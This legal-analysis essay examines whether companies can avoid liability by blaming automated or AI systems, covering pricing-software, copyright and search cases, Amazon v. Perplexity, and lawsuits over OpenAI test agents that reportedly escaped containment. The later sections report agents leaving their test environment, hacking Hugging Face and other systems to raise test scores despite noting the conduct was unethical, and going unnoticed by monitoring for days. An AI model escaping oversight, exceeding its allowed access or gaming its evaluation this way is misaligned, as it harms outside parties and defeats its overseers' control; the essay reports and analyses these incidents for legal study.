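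The best-known dispute concerns RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data on their rents and leases, which it used to recommend prices to all of them. The complaint quoted a landlord calling the arrangement "classic price fixing". Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the government alleged that RealPage made accepting one easier, partly through an auto-accept setting. The government did not need evidence that the landlords had met, because it relied on each landlord's own agreement with RealPage to share data and use the software.

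Renters had already sued RealPage and many landlords in federal court in Tennessee. In December 2023 Judge Waverly Crenshaw let the main case proceed. He thought the most persuasive evidence of an agreement among the landlords was that each had given RealPage its confidential data, knowing that RealPage required the same of the landlord's rivals and would use all the data to recommend prices. But he declined to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal price fixing, so the renters would have to prove that it harmed competition. Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, agreed in 2025 to pay $50 million to settle the renters' claims against it.

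The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage would stop using competitors' nonpublic data to calculate recommendations, and could train its models on nonpublic data only if it was at least 12 months old. It would also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, accept a monitor and cooperate in the government's case against landlords. It would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing. These terms restrict the program's data and design, so enforcing them would not require deciding whether a landlord or the software set a particular rent. But a settlement leaves no ruling on whether the landlords broke the law.

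Hotels had more success in Gibson v. Cendyn, a suit by guests who said that software had raised room prices on the Las Vegas Strip. The trial judge found no plausible agreement among the hotels. They had started using the software at different times over about ten years, none had to accept its recommendations, and the guests did not adequately allege that it pooled the hotels' confidential data. The guests did not appeal that part of the ruling and argued instead that the hotels' separate licenses with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument because the licenses did not limit how any hotel competed or set its prices. The ruling protects a firm that buys advice from the same source as its rivals, but it offers less protection to landlords accused of supplying one another's confidential data through such a source.

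European Union law also prohibits "concerted practices", a form of coordination that falls short of an agreement. In *Eturas*, decided in January 2016, the EU's Court of Justice considered what the use of a shared computer system could prove. Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a common online booking system. In August 2009 its administrator told them through the system that it would cap online discounts at 3%, and then changed the software to apply the cap. An agency could still offer a bigger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps.

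The court held that if an agency knew of the message, a judge could presume it had taken part in the coordination, even if it had never replied. The agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap, reporting it to the authorities, or offering other evidence, such as having regularly given larger discounts. But because of the presumption of innocence, the authorities could not prove that an agency knew the message's contents just by showing that it had been sent. They needed other evidence, so an agency that had simply kept using the system could still argue that it did not know.

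American judges can draw a similar inference. In 1939, in *Interstate Circuit v. United States*, the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had each received a letter proposing the same restrictions and naming the others as recipients. The distributors had gone along with the plan, knowing that it called for joint action. In both that case and *Eturas*, however, a person had proposed the plan to the firms.

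In simulations published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues found that simple pricing programs that learn, set to compete with one another, came to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. If two shops' programs did this, customers would pay more, but neither shop would have agreed to anything. The shops might not be liable even if their staff later noticed, because under the Sherman Act a shop may knowingly keep its price high in the expectation that its rival will do the same. By contrast, evidence of what employees knew counted against State Farm in *Bockhorst*, and it could have counted against B2C2.

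## Where the argument has worked, including Amazon v. Perplexity

Price-fixing law usually requires an agreement, and some other laws require the defendant itself to have done a particular thing, such as copying a film, publishing a libel or entering a computer. The no-act claim has won cases under these laws. The companies that won argued that a customer had used their system, not that the system had acted alone.

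### Who makes the copy

In American copyright law, a person who copies a protected work without permission is liable even if he didn't know it was protected. An internet company whose machines copy whatever passes through them therefore can't escape liability by showing that it didn't know or was careful. In *Religious Tech. Center v. Netcom On-Line Comm*, Whyte (1995) had to decide whether such a company itself does the copying.

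Dennis Erlich, a Scientology minister turned critic, posted parts of works by the church's founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to an online discussion group. His messages went first to a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from home for about 500 paying users, and then to Netcom, a large internet access provider. Netcom's software automatically copied them, kept them for 11 days and made them available to other computers around the world. The owners of Hubbard's copyrights asked Netcom to cut Erlich off. Netcom replied that it could not do so without cutting off all of Klemesrud's users, and the owners sued.

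Judge Whyte accepted that there were copies on Netcom's computers but held that Netcom had not made them. He compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it. Even under a strict liability statute, he wrote, there should be "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when a customer merely uses a company's system to make a copy. This became the volitional conduct requirement. The name is a little misleading, because the requirement concerns whose act caused the copy, not what anyone intended.

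His main reason was that every computer that carried the discussion group did what Netcom's did, so a rule that made Netcom liable would have made all their operators liable, although none could realistically check everything that passed through. The copyright owners could also already sue Erlich.

Netcom still faced a claim of contributory infringement, which applies to a company that knows of someone else's infringement and substantially helps with it. On December 29, 1994, Netcom received a letter about Erlich's postings, and it admitted that it had not looked at the postings. Whyte held that a trial would have to decide whether Netcom knew, or should have known, about the infringement in time to stop the postings from spreading. As in *Kane*, the staff's response to a warning mattered more than what the software had done before it. In 1998 Congress adopted a similar approach. Companies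 that host their customers' material are protected from damages if, among other conditions, they promptly remove infringing copies once they have notice.

In 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, extended Whyte's reasoning beyond internet providers. The cable company Cablevision planned to let customers record television programs on hard disks at its premises instead of on a box at home. Television networks and film studios argued that Cablevision would be copying their programs.

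The court had to decide whether Cablevision made each copy by running a system whose only purpose was copying, or the customer did by ordering it to record a particular program. It chose the customer, reasoning that the person who presses the button on a home video recorder clearly makes the recording, whoever built or owns the machine. The trial judge had compared Cablevision to a copy shop that prints course packs for professors, which is liable for the copies. The appeals judges disagreed because a shop employee chooses to operate the copier after receiving a request, whereas an automatic system "engages in no volitional conduct".

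That answer would let a shop escape direct liability by replacing its employee with a machine, even though the customer asks for the same thing and receives the same copy either way. The court said that contributory infringement would still protect copyright owners. But contributory infringement requires that somebody else has infringed, and the Supreme Court had held in 1984 that people may generally record television at home to watch later. If the customers' recordings were lawful, nobody would be liable for them. The networks had given up any claim of contributory infringement, so they lost on this point.

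Some earlier courts had taken the other view, including a New York court that in 1973 held a store liable for tapes copied on its machines, whether customers or employees operated them. Goldman (2008), in *“DVR as a Service” Isn’t Copyright Infringement*, welcomed the Cablevision result but noted how much adverse precedent the court had to override. The Supreme Court came closer to the objectors' view in 2014, in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo*. Aereo gave each subscriber a tiny antenna and streamed whatever broadcast the subscriber selected. By six votes to three, the justices held that Aereo itself publicly performed the programs, mainly because it closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had meant to regulate. Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have held that the subscribers did the performing because they chose what to watch. The decision concerned performance, not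 copying, so it did not overrule the Cablevision decision.

### Google's search snippets

An English judge reached a similar result in a libel case. Metropolitan International Schools sold distance-learning courses in computer game design under the name Train2Game. In March 2009, someone on an American web forum started a discussion titled "Train2Game new SCAM for Scheidegger". Scheidegger was a former name of the company. Google's search results showed the title in a snippet, the short extract beneath a link, and the company sued both Google and the forum's owner.

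In *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation*, Eady (2009) held that Google had not published the defamatory words in its search results, emphasizing that it compiled its index "purely automatically" and ranked the results without human intervention. According to Out-Law's *Google is not liable for defamatory snippets in search results*, Google was not a publisher even after it had been told of the libel. That goes further than Netcom, where a warning could have made the provider liable. The judge, quoted in IPwars' *Google and facilitating or authorising* (2009), reasoned that a website operator can delete an offending page, but Google could not press a button to stop the words from reappearing because it did not control what people would search for. Google had promptly blocked the specific addresses it was told about.

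The reasoning depends on what was feasible in 2009, and a search engine that can recognize a phrase can also leave it out. Three years later, in *Trkulja v Google*, the Australian judge Justice Beach declined to follow that reasoning. A jury had awarded A$200,000 to a man whom Google's search results had associated with Melbourne criminals. Beach upheld the verdict, reasoning that Google intended to publish what its automatic systems produced because it had designed them to do so. That argument could apply to nearly any automatic system, including Cablevision's recorder.

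Eady's ruling is poor authority for cases about AI-generated summaries. The snippet repeated a forum user's words, which the company could sue over directly, whereas the AI Overviews in the Munich case contained new claims.

### What Perplexity's shopping assistant did

Amazon v. Perplexity is the first federal appeals decision on whether a developer is responsible under computer-intrusion law for what its AI agent does on someone else's website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser then sends the resulting requests to Amazon. Users could also have the Assistant shop in their password-protected Amazon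 accounts.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that let Amazon recognize and block it. After trying technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. The federal statute prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. A company that sues under it must also show at least $5,000 in losses.

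On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the lawsuit is pending. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably win. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company needed Facebook's permission as well as its users' permission to keep using Facebook's computers. Under that reasoning, an Amazon customer could not authorize Perplexity once Amazon had refused. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect.

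### The appeal ruling

On August 4 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction. Chesney had asked whether Perplexity had permission, but the panel first asked who had entered Amazon's computers.

The panel rejected the idea that the Assistant itself had accessed Amazon, because "whoever" in the statute means a person or a company. However advanced the Assistant is, the judges wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). That rules out treating the Assistant as a separate actor, but it did not make Perplexity responsible in the way that Air Canada was for its chatbot. The panel held that the user accessed Amazon "with the help of the Assistant".

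Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the judges ruled out Perplexity as the party that entered Amazon's servers. They first found that only the user's browser communicated directly with those servers. Amazon argued that Perplexity had still entered indirectly, using the Assistant as its tool, because Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not "by themselves" amount to entering Amazon's servers.

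That comparison understates what the Assistant does. A browser that fills in an address makes no choices, but when a user asks for a cheap kettle, Perplexity's servers decide which pages to open and what to click. The panel acknowledged that the Assistant did more than the browser extension in an earlier case involving Meta, which only collected data Meta had already sent to the user. But it thought the absence of any direct connection to Amazon was more important.

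The rule of lenity, under which judges interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor, also supported the court's reading. It mattered in this civil lawsuit because the same words of the statute apply in criminal prosecutions. Under Amazon's reading, Perplexity's users might be guilty of helping it break into Amazon. The judges also saw the statute as a law against hacking, and thought Amazon's reading would take it far from that purpose.

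The California claim failed for the same reason. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the panel also held that Amazon's evidence of harm was weak and abstract. One example was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

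### What remains open

The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges also did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. They left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a website.

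On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. It argued that the panel had reviewed the injunction under the wrong standard and that the decision might dominate an area with little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon also said the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The court rejected the request on September 10, and the lawsuit continues in the trial court.

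Amazon's concern is serious. A shop has ordinary reasons to refuse automated customers, including fraud and the cost of serving them, and Amazon had told Perplexity no. The panel answered in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. That can work. The data company hiQ won its argument under the anti-hacking statute in the Ninth Circuit in 2022 but then lost to LinkedIn for breach of contract, agreeing to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. But Amazon's terms bind its customers, so the most direct way to use them would be to close the accounts of people who shop through the Assistant, and nothing in the record suggested that Amazon had done so.

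The ruling therefore moves some legal risk from Perplexity to its users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon might bring claims against those users directly. He is uneasy about people being sued for breaking website terms they have never read, but he also thinks a site that has clearly refused a kind of visitor has some claim to the law's support.

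The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, called the decision legally and technically right because users operate the tool. McCarthy, a critic of the March injunction, also welcomed it. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) supports the result but not the test. Many AI agents now run on the developer's computers instead of the user's, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. If a user asked such an agent for the same kettle, the developer's machine would contact Amazon directly, and the developer might be liable even though the errand would look the same to the user.

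The route of the messages can also point away from the person responsible. A criminal who infects thousands of home computers and uses them to break into a bank may never connect his own server to the bank, but nobody would say the homeowners broke in. Unlike Perplexity's user, who had asked for the shopping, they had not asked for anything.

Wu would have courts ask whether the agent was acting for the user or for its developer. They would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's permission to enter, and the website could rebut this by showing that the developer was using the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. Wu's test matches the appeal of Perplexity's defense better than the panel's test does. It is also harder for a website to use, because a website like Amazon can see the requests that reach its servers but not the instruction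 that a customer typed. Wu responds that the lawsuit would bring out the rest of the evidence.

### GEMA v. OpenAI and the limits of the user's command

OpenAI made a similar argument in Germany and lost. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced largely intact in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the copies because ChatGPT produced text only when prompted. In November 2025, Munich Regional Court I held OpenAI responsible. The court found that OpenAI had chosen the training data and had designed and trained the models, that the models had memorized the lyrics, and that the users' prompts had contributed little to the content. The judgment was open to appeal.

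The German courts do not reject the American idea outright. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about an online video recorder, that a customer makes the copy if his command triggers a fully automatic recording. A person who asks ChatGPT for a song's lyrics also chooses the song as precisely as Cablevision's customers chose a program. But those customers recorded broadcasts that the channels had scheduled, while the lyrics were already in ChatGPT's models when the user asked. That makes ChatGPT closer to Cablevision's video-on-demand service, where the company selected and stored the programs beforehand and, as the Second Circuit noted, had far more control than over its customers' recordings.

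The argument has worked best where a user directed the specific act and the company's system carried out whatever users asked without supplying the content. It also helped that someone else could answer for the harm. Whyte said explicitly that Erlich could, and Metropolitan International Schools could pursue the forum. The kind of law also matters, because a claim that Perplexity had carelessly built an agent that damaged a website would concern how the agent was built, which no user directed.

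A specific instruction is easy to identify when a customer presses a record button. It is harder to identify with an AI agent, because people use agents mainly to avoid handling the details themselves. Someone who tells an agent to furnish an apartment for $2,000 has not chosen the shops or the furniture, or asked the agent to ignore a shop's refusal to deal with AI agents. The panel did not have to decide how much of an act a user must direct before it counts as the user's own. OpenAI could not have used Perplexity's argument when its agents broke into Hugging Face, because no user had told them to.

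## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No user had asked for the break-in, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI picked the target. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. Three civil suits followed in San Francisco Superior Court, on September 29, November 12 and November 16. No court had ruled on any of them by early December, so the claims about what OpenAI knew and neglected are still allegations.

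### Suing under the state hacking law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued first. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part in the breach to get data that would improve their test scores. It also alleges that OpenAI ran the test without its classifiers, the programs meant to stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI to enter other people's computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. It is not asking for damages.

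Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the nonprofit went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing. Its absence complicates the case because California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act lets the owner of an attacked computer sue for losses, and LASST does not own Hugging Face's computers. LASST instead sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks another law. It has to prove that it lost money or property because of the practice and that OpenAI broke the hacking law.

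LASST claims staff time as its loss, saying its employees "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the breach. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held, in California Medical Association v. Aetna, that such time can count if the work served the organization's existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI may reply that the briefings were preparation for the lawsuit, because LASST is a group of legal advocates that went on to sue over the same breach. If a judge agreed, the case would end without any ruling on AI agents.

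The hacking law LASST relies on requires that OpenAI accessed the computers, or caused access to them, "knowingly and without permission" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Lack of permission is easy to show. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's two theories of knowledge. One is that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems. The other is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

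The theory about the agents' own knowledge rests on records of the text they generated while working. LASST cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that some agents, in their reasoning, described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If a human employee had written that, a court would probably attribute the knowledge to the company, as the court in *Bockhorst* did with State Farm's employees. But the knowledge that the law attributes to a company is the knowledge of people, and the Ninth Circuit had just called an AI assistant a tool in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. LASST would be asking a judge to accept that an agent can know things, which is half of the separate-actor claim, and to treat that knowledge as OpenAI's.

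The records may be more useful as evidence about the staff. Anyone reading them at the time would have seen that something was wrong, so it matters who was reading them and when. LASST alleges that on July 5 OpenAI took offline a part of the test environment that its agents had compromised, and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents were attacking Hugging Face by July 10. If the staff understood on July 5 that agents had escaped, the case resembles *Kane*, where the hospitals were in trouble because of what they did after an employee showed them the likely errors. If the staff thought they were repairing a fault in one internal system, they knew much less.

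Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarizes LASST's position that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. LASST's fallback is willful blindness, which is hard to prove. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Poor monitoring meets that test only if someone chose to keep it poor to avoid finding out.

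LASST answers the "rogue AI" account with section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which since January 2026 has barred the defense that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". The section defeats the claim that the agents were a separate actor, but it doesn't supply the missing proof of knowledge, because OpenAI can deny that its staff knew without relying on the agents' autonomy.

The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits "unfair" practices, even if they break no other law, and LASST argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to make outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. This claim does not depend on the hacking law's knowledge requirement. California courts have not settled on one definition of unfairness in such cases, but a common test weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. Under that test, OpenAI would have to defend how it ran its experiments.

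LASST may still have drafted its request too narrowly. It asks the court to stop OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other computers. If agents escaped again, OpenAI could reply that it had not known, and the parties would have the same dispute again. LASST also requests an order against unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. That order would be more useful because a judge could apply it to the testing, but it too is limited to practices that OpenAI "knowingly" employs.

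### Treating the lack of control as the wrong

On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which develops AI through two subsidiaries. Their lawyers include Whitmer and the law firm that represents LASST. The nonprofits also sued under the Unfair Competition Law and are seeking an injunction.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the Hugging Face breach, then alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. News reports that the nonprofits cite attribute the last two incidents to Anthropic's models.

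Unlike LASST, these claimants do not argue that anyone knew about a particular attack. They accept the "rogue" account, saying that the agents acted "without human control" and that the companies know nobody has a reliable way to control such systems. On this view, the wrong is people's decision to keep building and running the systems, so a company that answered "the AI did it" would be confirming the accusation.

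The nonprofits, like LASST, must show that they lost money or property themselves. They must then show that the companies' conduct was unlawful, unfair or misleading. Much of their evidence is what the companies' leaders have said about the dangers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, has said he sees about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

These statements make it harder for the companies to claim surprise, but they are very general. A belief that advanced AI might one day cause a catastrophe is weak evidence of whether Google, for example, was careless with a particular agent this year. The claim also has the same weakness as Mark Walters's argument that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, which the Georgia court rejected because it amounted to strict liability. A judge in San Francisco may be similarly unwilling to decide, in one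 lawsuit, whether five companies should keep developing their main product. The nonprofits would have a stronger case if they identified particular precautions that each company failed to take.

Anthropic warned in September that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. The nonprofits also cite Anthropic's amended share registration filing of November 10, in which they say the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

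Companies list risks in these filings partly so that investors cannot later accuse them of hiding those risks, so the warnings tend to be broad and are not admissions of liability. The warnings could still hurt Anthropic in a negligence case, because it would struggle to argue that no reasonable person expected a kind of harm it had described to its investors.

### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI four days later. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance. The second, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that it misled its users and the public about how it tested its models. Bonta is asking for an injunction, an order to remove the danger, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. A public prosecutor does not have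 to show a loss of his own, a requirement that could end the nonprofits' cases.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, such as clean air or safe roads. California's courts applied the idea to lead paint in *People v. ConAgra* (2017). The appeals court required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use inside homes, not just that they should have known. But they did not have to know which child in which house would be poisoned.

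If a judge applied the same rule to OpenAI, the state would have to prove that OpenAI knew its tests endangered outsiders, but not that anyone there knew about the attack on Hugging Face. That is much easier to prove than what LASST must show under the hacking law. It also explains why the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* emphasizes OpenAI's decision to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

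OpenAI can object that nuisance law usually deals with lasting conditions, such as pollution or lead paint, and that this attack was over in about two and a half days. The state answers that the attack was one of many. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Earlier incidents affected RubyGems, a public library of software, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In one case, the state says, agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. A judge would need to know how serious each incident was, since an agent briefly reaching an off-limits website is much less dangerous than 700 agents attacking a company.

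In its claim about misleading statements, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Under the Unfair Competition Law, prosecutors need to prove only that such statements were likely to deceive people, not that OpenAI meant to deceive them. Blaming the agents does not answer this claim, because people wrote the assurances.

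This claim may also account for most of the potential penalties. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would come to $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Penalties for misleading statements can add up much faster. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge had counted each deceptive communication separately, at $1,250 each.

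### "Entirely foreseeable"

California rejects the "rogue AI" account more directly than the other claimants do. Its lawyers write that the reporting and OpenAI's own statements have evoked "science fiction fantasies", but that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Attorney General Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal).

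The same complaint describes OpenAI's models as systems that "do not behave predictably". This is compatible with the harm being foreseeable if foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought. A developer that knows its models are good at hacking, and that they sometimes take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task, can predict that some of them may attack somebody if they get out, even if it could not have predicted that the target would be Hugging Face.

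Even if the harm was foreseeable, OpenAI was not necessarily careless. It presumably foresaw that agents might escape, since it built a closed environment to hold them. It also had a legitimate reason to remove some safeguards, because a test of a model's hacking ability measures very little if the model refuses to hack. The state's stronger arguments concern containment and monitoring. If the allegations are right, OpenAI removed one layer of protection without making the others strong enough to compensate, then failed to notice for days that hundreds of agents were attacking another company.

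The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. An employee who saw a warning and ignored it knew of the problem, which would help LASST under the hacking law and the state under nuisance law, while one who missed it was at most careless. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta made the stronger claim in his newsletter, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags".

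Most of the evidence on this point is in OpenAI's internal messages and logs. The attorney general's office subpoenaed the company in September and complains that it received mainly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. As in the UnitedHealth case, the claimants may have to reach discovery to learn what employees knew, so OpenAI has a lot to gain from an early dismissal.

### OpenAI's replies

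OpenAI's reported responses have been statements to the press. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the Hugging Face attack "a serious incident", pointed to the company's actions since, and described the LASST suit as "completely without merit". OpenAI has published a technical report on the attack and says it has improved safety since the summer. It does not claim in any of these statements that the agents, rather than the company, are responsible.

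OpenAI replied to California that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab faces. A defendant generally cannot escape liability by showing that others did the same and the state has not sued them. OpenAI's claim does have some support, since the nonprofits sued five companies over similar conduct, and Axios reported in September that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents.

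The reply could matter more as evidence. If other labs contained and monitored their agents no better, OpenAI could argue that it met the industry's standard of care, as Tesla did by comparing its Autopilot with 70 other models. The comparison would not settle the question, because a whole industry can be careless. It would also undermine any claim that the attack was unforeseeable, since labs should expect a problem they all face.

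OpenAI could make a more serious complaint about incentives. LASST took much of its account from OpenAI's technical report and METR's report, which came out on the same day. A developer whose disclosures are used to sue it may publish less next time. Courts could reduce that risk by imposing smaller penalties on developers that disclose promptly and fully, but the state would reply that OpenAI has not been forthcoming.

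### Intent when nobody chose the target

Claims are harder to win under federal law than under California's, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, even for offenses that require only recklessness about the damage or no fault about it at all. Intent is rarely disputed in an ordinary hacking case, because a person chose the victim and typed the commands. It is easier to dispute in OpenAI's case, because people chose the test and its goal but the agents chose Hugging Face.

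In 1986 Congress raised the standard for unauthorized access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to protect people who access someone else's computer by mistake. Without that protection, an engineer whose faulty script contacted the wrong server could face prosecution.

The closest precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. Morris did not choose the machines individually. He tried to limit the copying but misjudged how fast the program would spread, and it crashed computers at universities and military sites. He argued that he had not intended the damage. In 1991 the Second Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorized access, but not the damage.

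*United States v. Morris* shows that a person can intend a break-in without choosing the victim. The case isn't enough for prosecutors to show that OpenAI intended one, because Morris designed his program to enter computers he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents inside a closed environment. Bad containment suggests carelessness, perhaps recklessness, but the attempt to contain the agents is also evidence that the company did not want them to get out.

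Prosecutors could argue instead that OpenAI knew a break-in was practically certain, which the law often treats as equivalent to intending it. If each run of a test has a 1% chance of ending in an attack on an outsider, the chance of at least one attack in 500 independent runs is above 99%, and a developer that knows these figures knows that an attack is almost certain. But courts do not usually treat this kind of statistical knowledge as intent. For example, a company that builds many skyscrapers can expect some workers to die, but prosecutors do not charge it with murder on that basis. The argument would be stronger if a developer repeatedly saw agents escape from one particular test and kept running it unchanged.

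Amazon v. Perplexity concerned who had entered the computer, not what anyone intended, so it does not help with this question. Even if a court decided that OpenAI itself had entered Hugging Face's servers, the court would still have to find that somebody at the company intended the entry.

When a charge depends on knowledge or intent, a developer has an incentive to watch its agents less, because the company is safer if its employees know less. Willful blindness applies only if the developer deliberately avoids the facts. Inattention does not protect a developer in this way against negligence and nuisance claims. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, although American courts often refuse to award damages in such cases for purely financial losses.

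### The Medicare portal in Australia

An earlier breach in Australia raises the same problem in criminal law. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

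Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offense to cause unauthorized access to restricted data, meaning data behind a password or similar control. Prosecutors could probably prove causation and the link to Australia easily. A person "causes" access if his conduct substantially contributes to it, which could cover the employees who ran the agent, and the offense applies to people abroad if the result occurs in Australia. But the accused must also have intended to cause the access and known that it was unauthorized. An employee who started a test without expecting the agent to enter a government portal had neither the intent nor the knowledge.

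The Code has an unusual rule that might fill the gap. When an offense requires intention or knowledge, prosecutors can attribute that state of mind to a company that authorized or permitted the offense. They can prove permission by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or didn't require obeying it. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety" is the sort of claim an Australian prosecutor would need to prove. But evidence of haste falls well short of showing that OpenAI tolerated hacking, and prosecutors have rarely used the rule, so a conviction on the known facts looks unlikely.

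OpenAI has apologized to Australia's parliament. An apology may be an admission that the agent was OpenAI's and that the company should have prevented the breach. It is not an admission that anyone intended the breach, so it could help someone suing for negligence but would add little to a criminal case.

The government is planning tighter rules on AI. Longer sentences for the existing hacking offenses would make no difference to a case like this one, because the obstacle is proving intent. Australia has a better model in its law on foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company has been guilty of an offense if an associate, such as an employee or contractor, bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent it. If a similar rule covered hacking by AI agents, OpenAI would have to explain its containment and monitoring, and it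 would no longer matter that nobody there had heard of the portal. Parliament would have to change the wording, though, because the bribery offense still depends on a person having paid or offered the bribe.

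## Laws written to bar the defense

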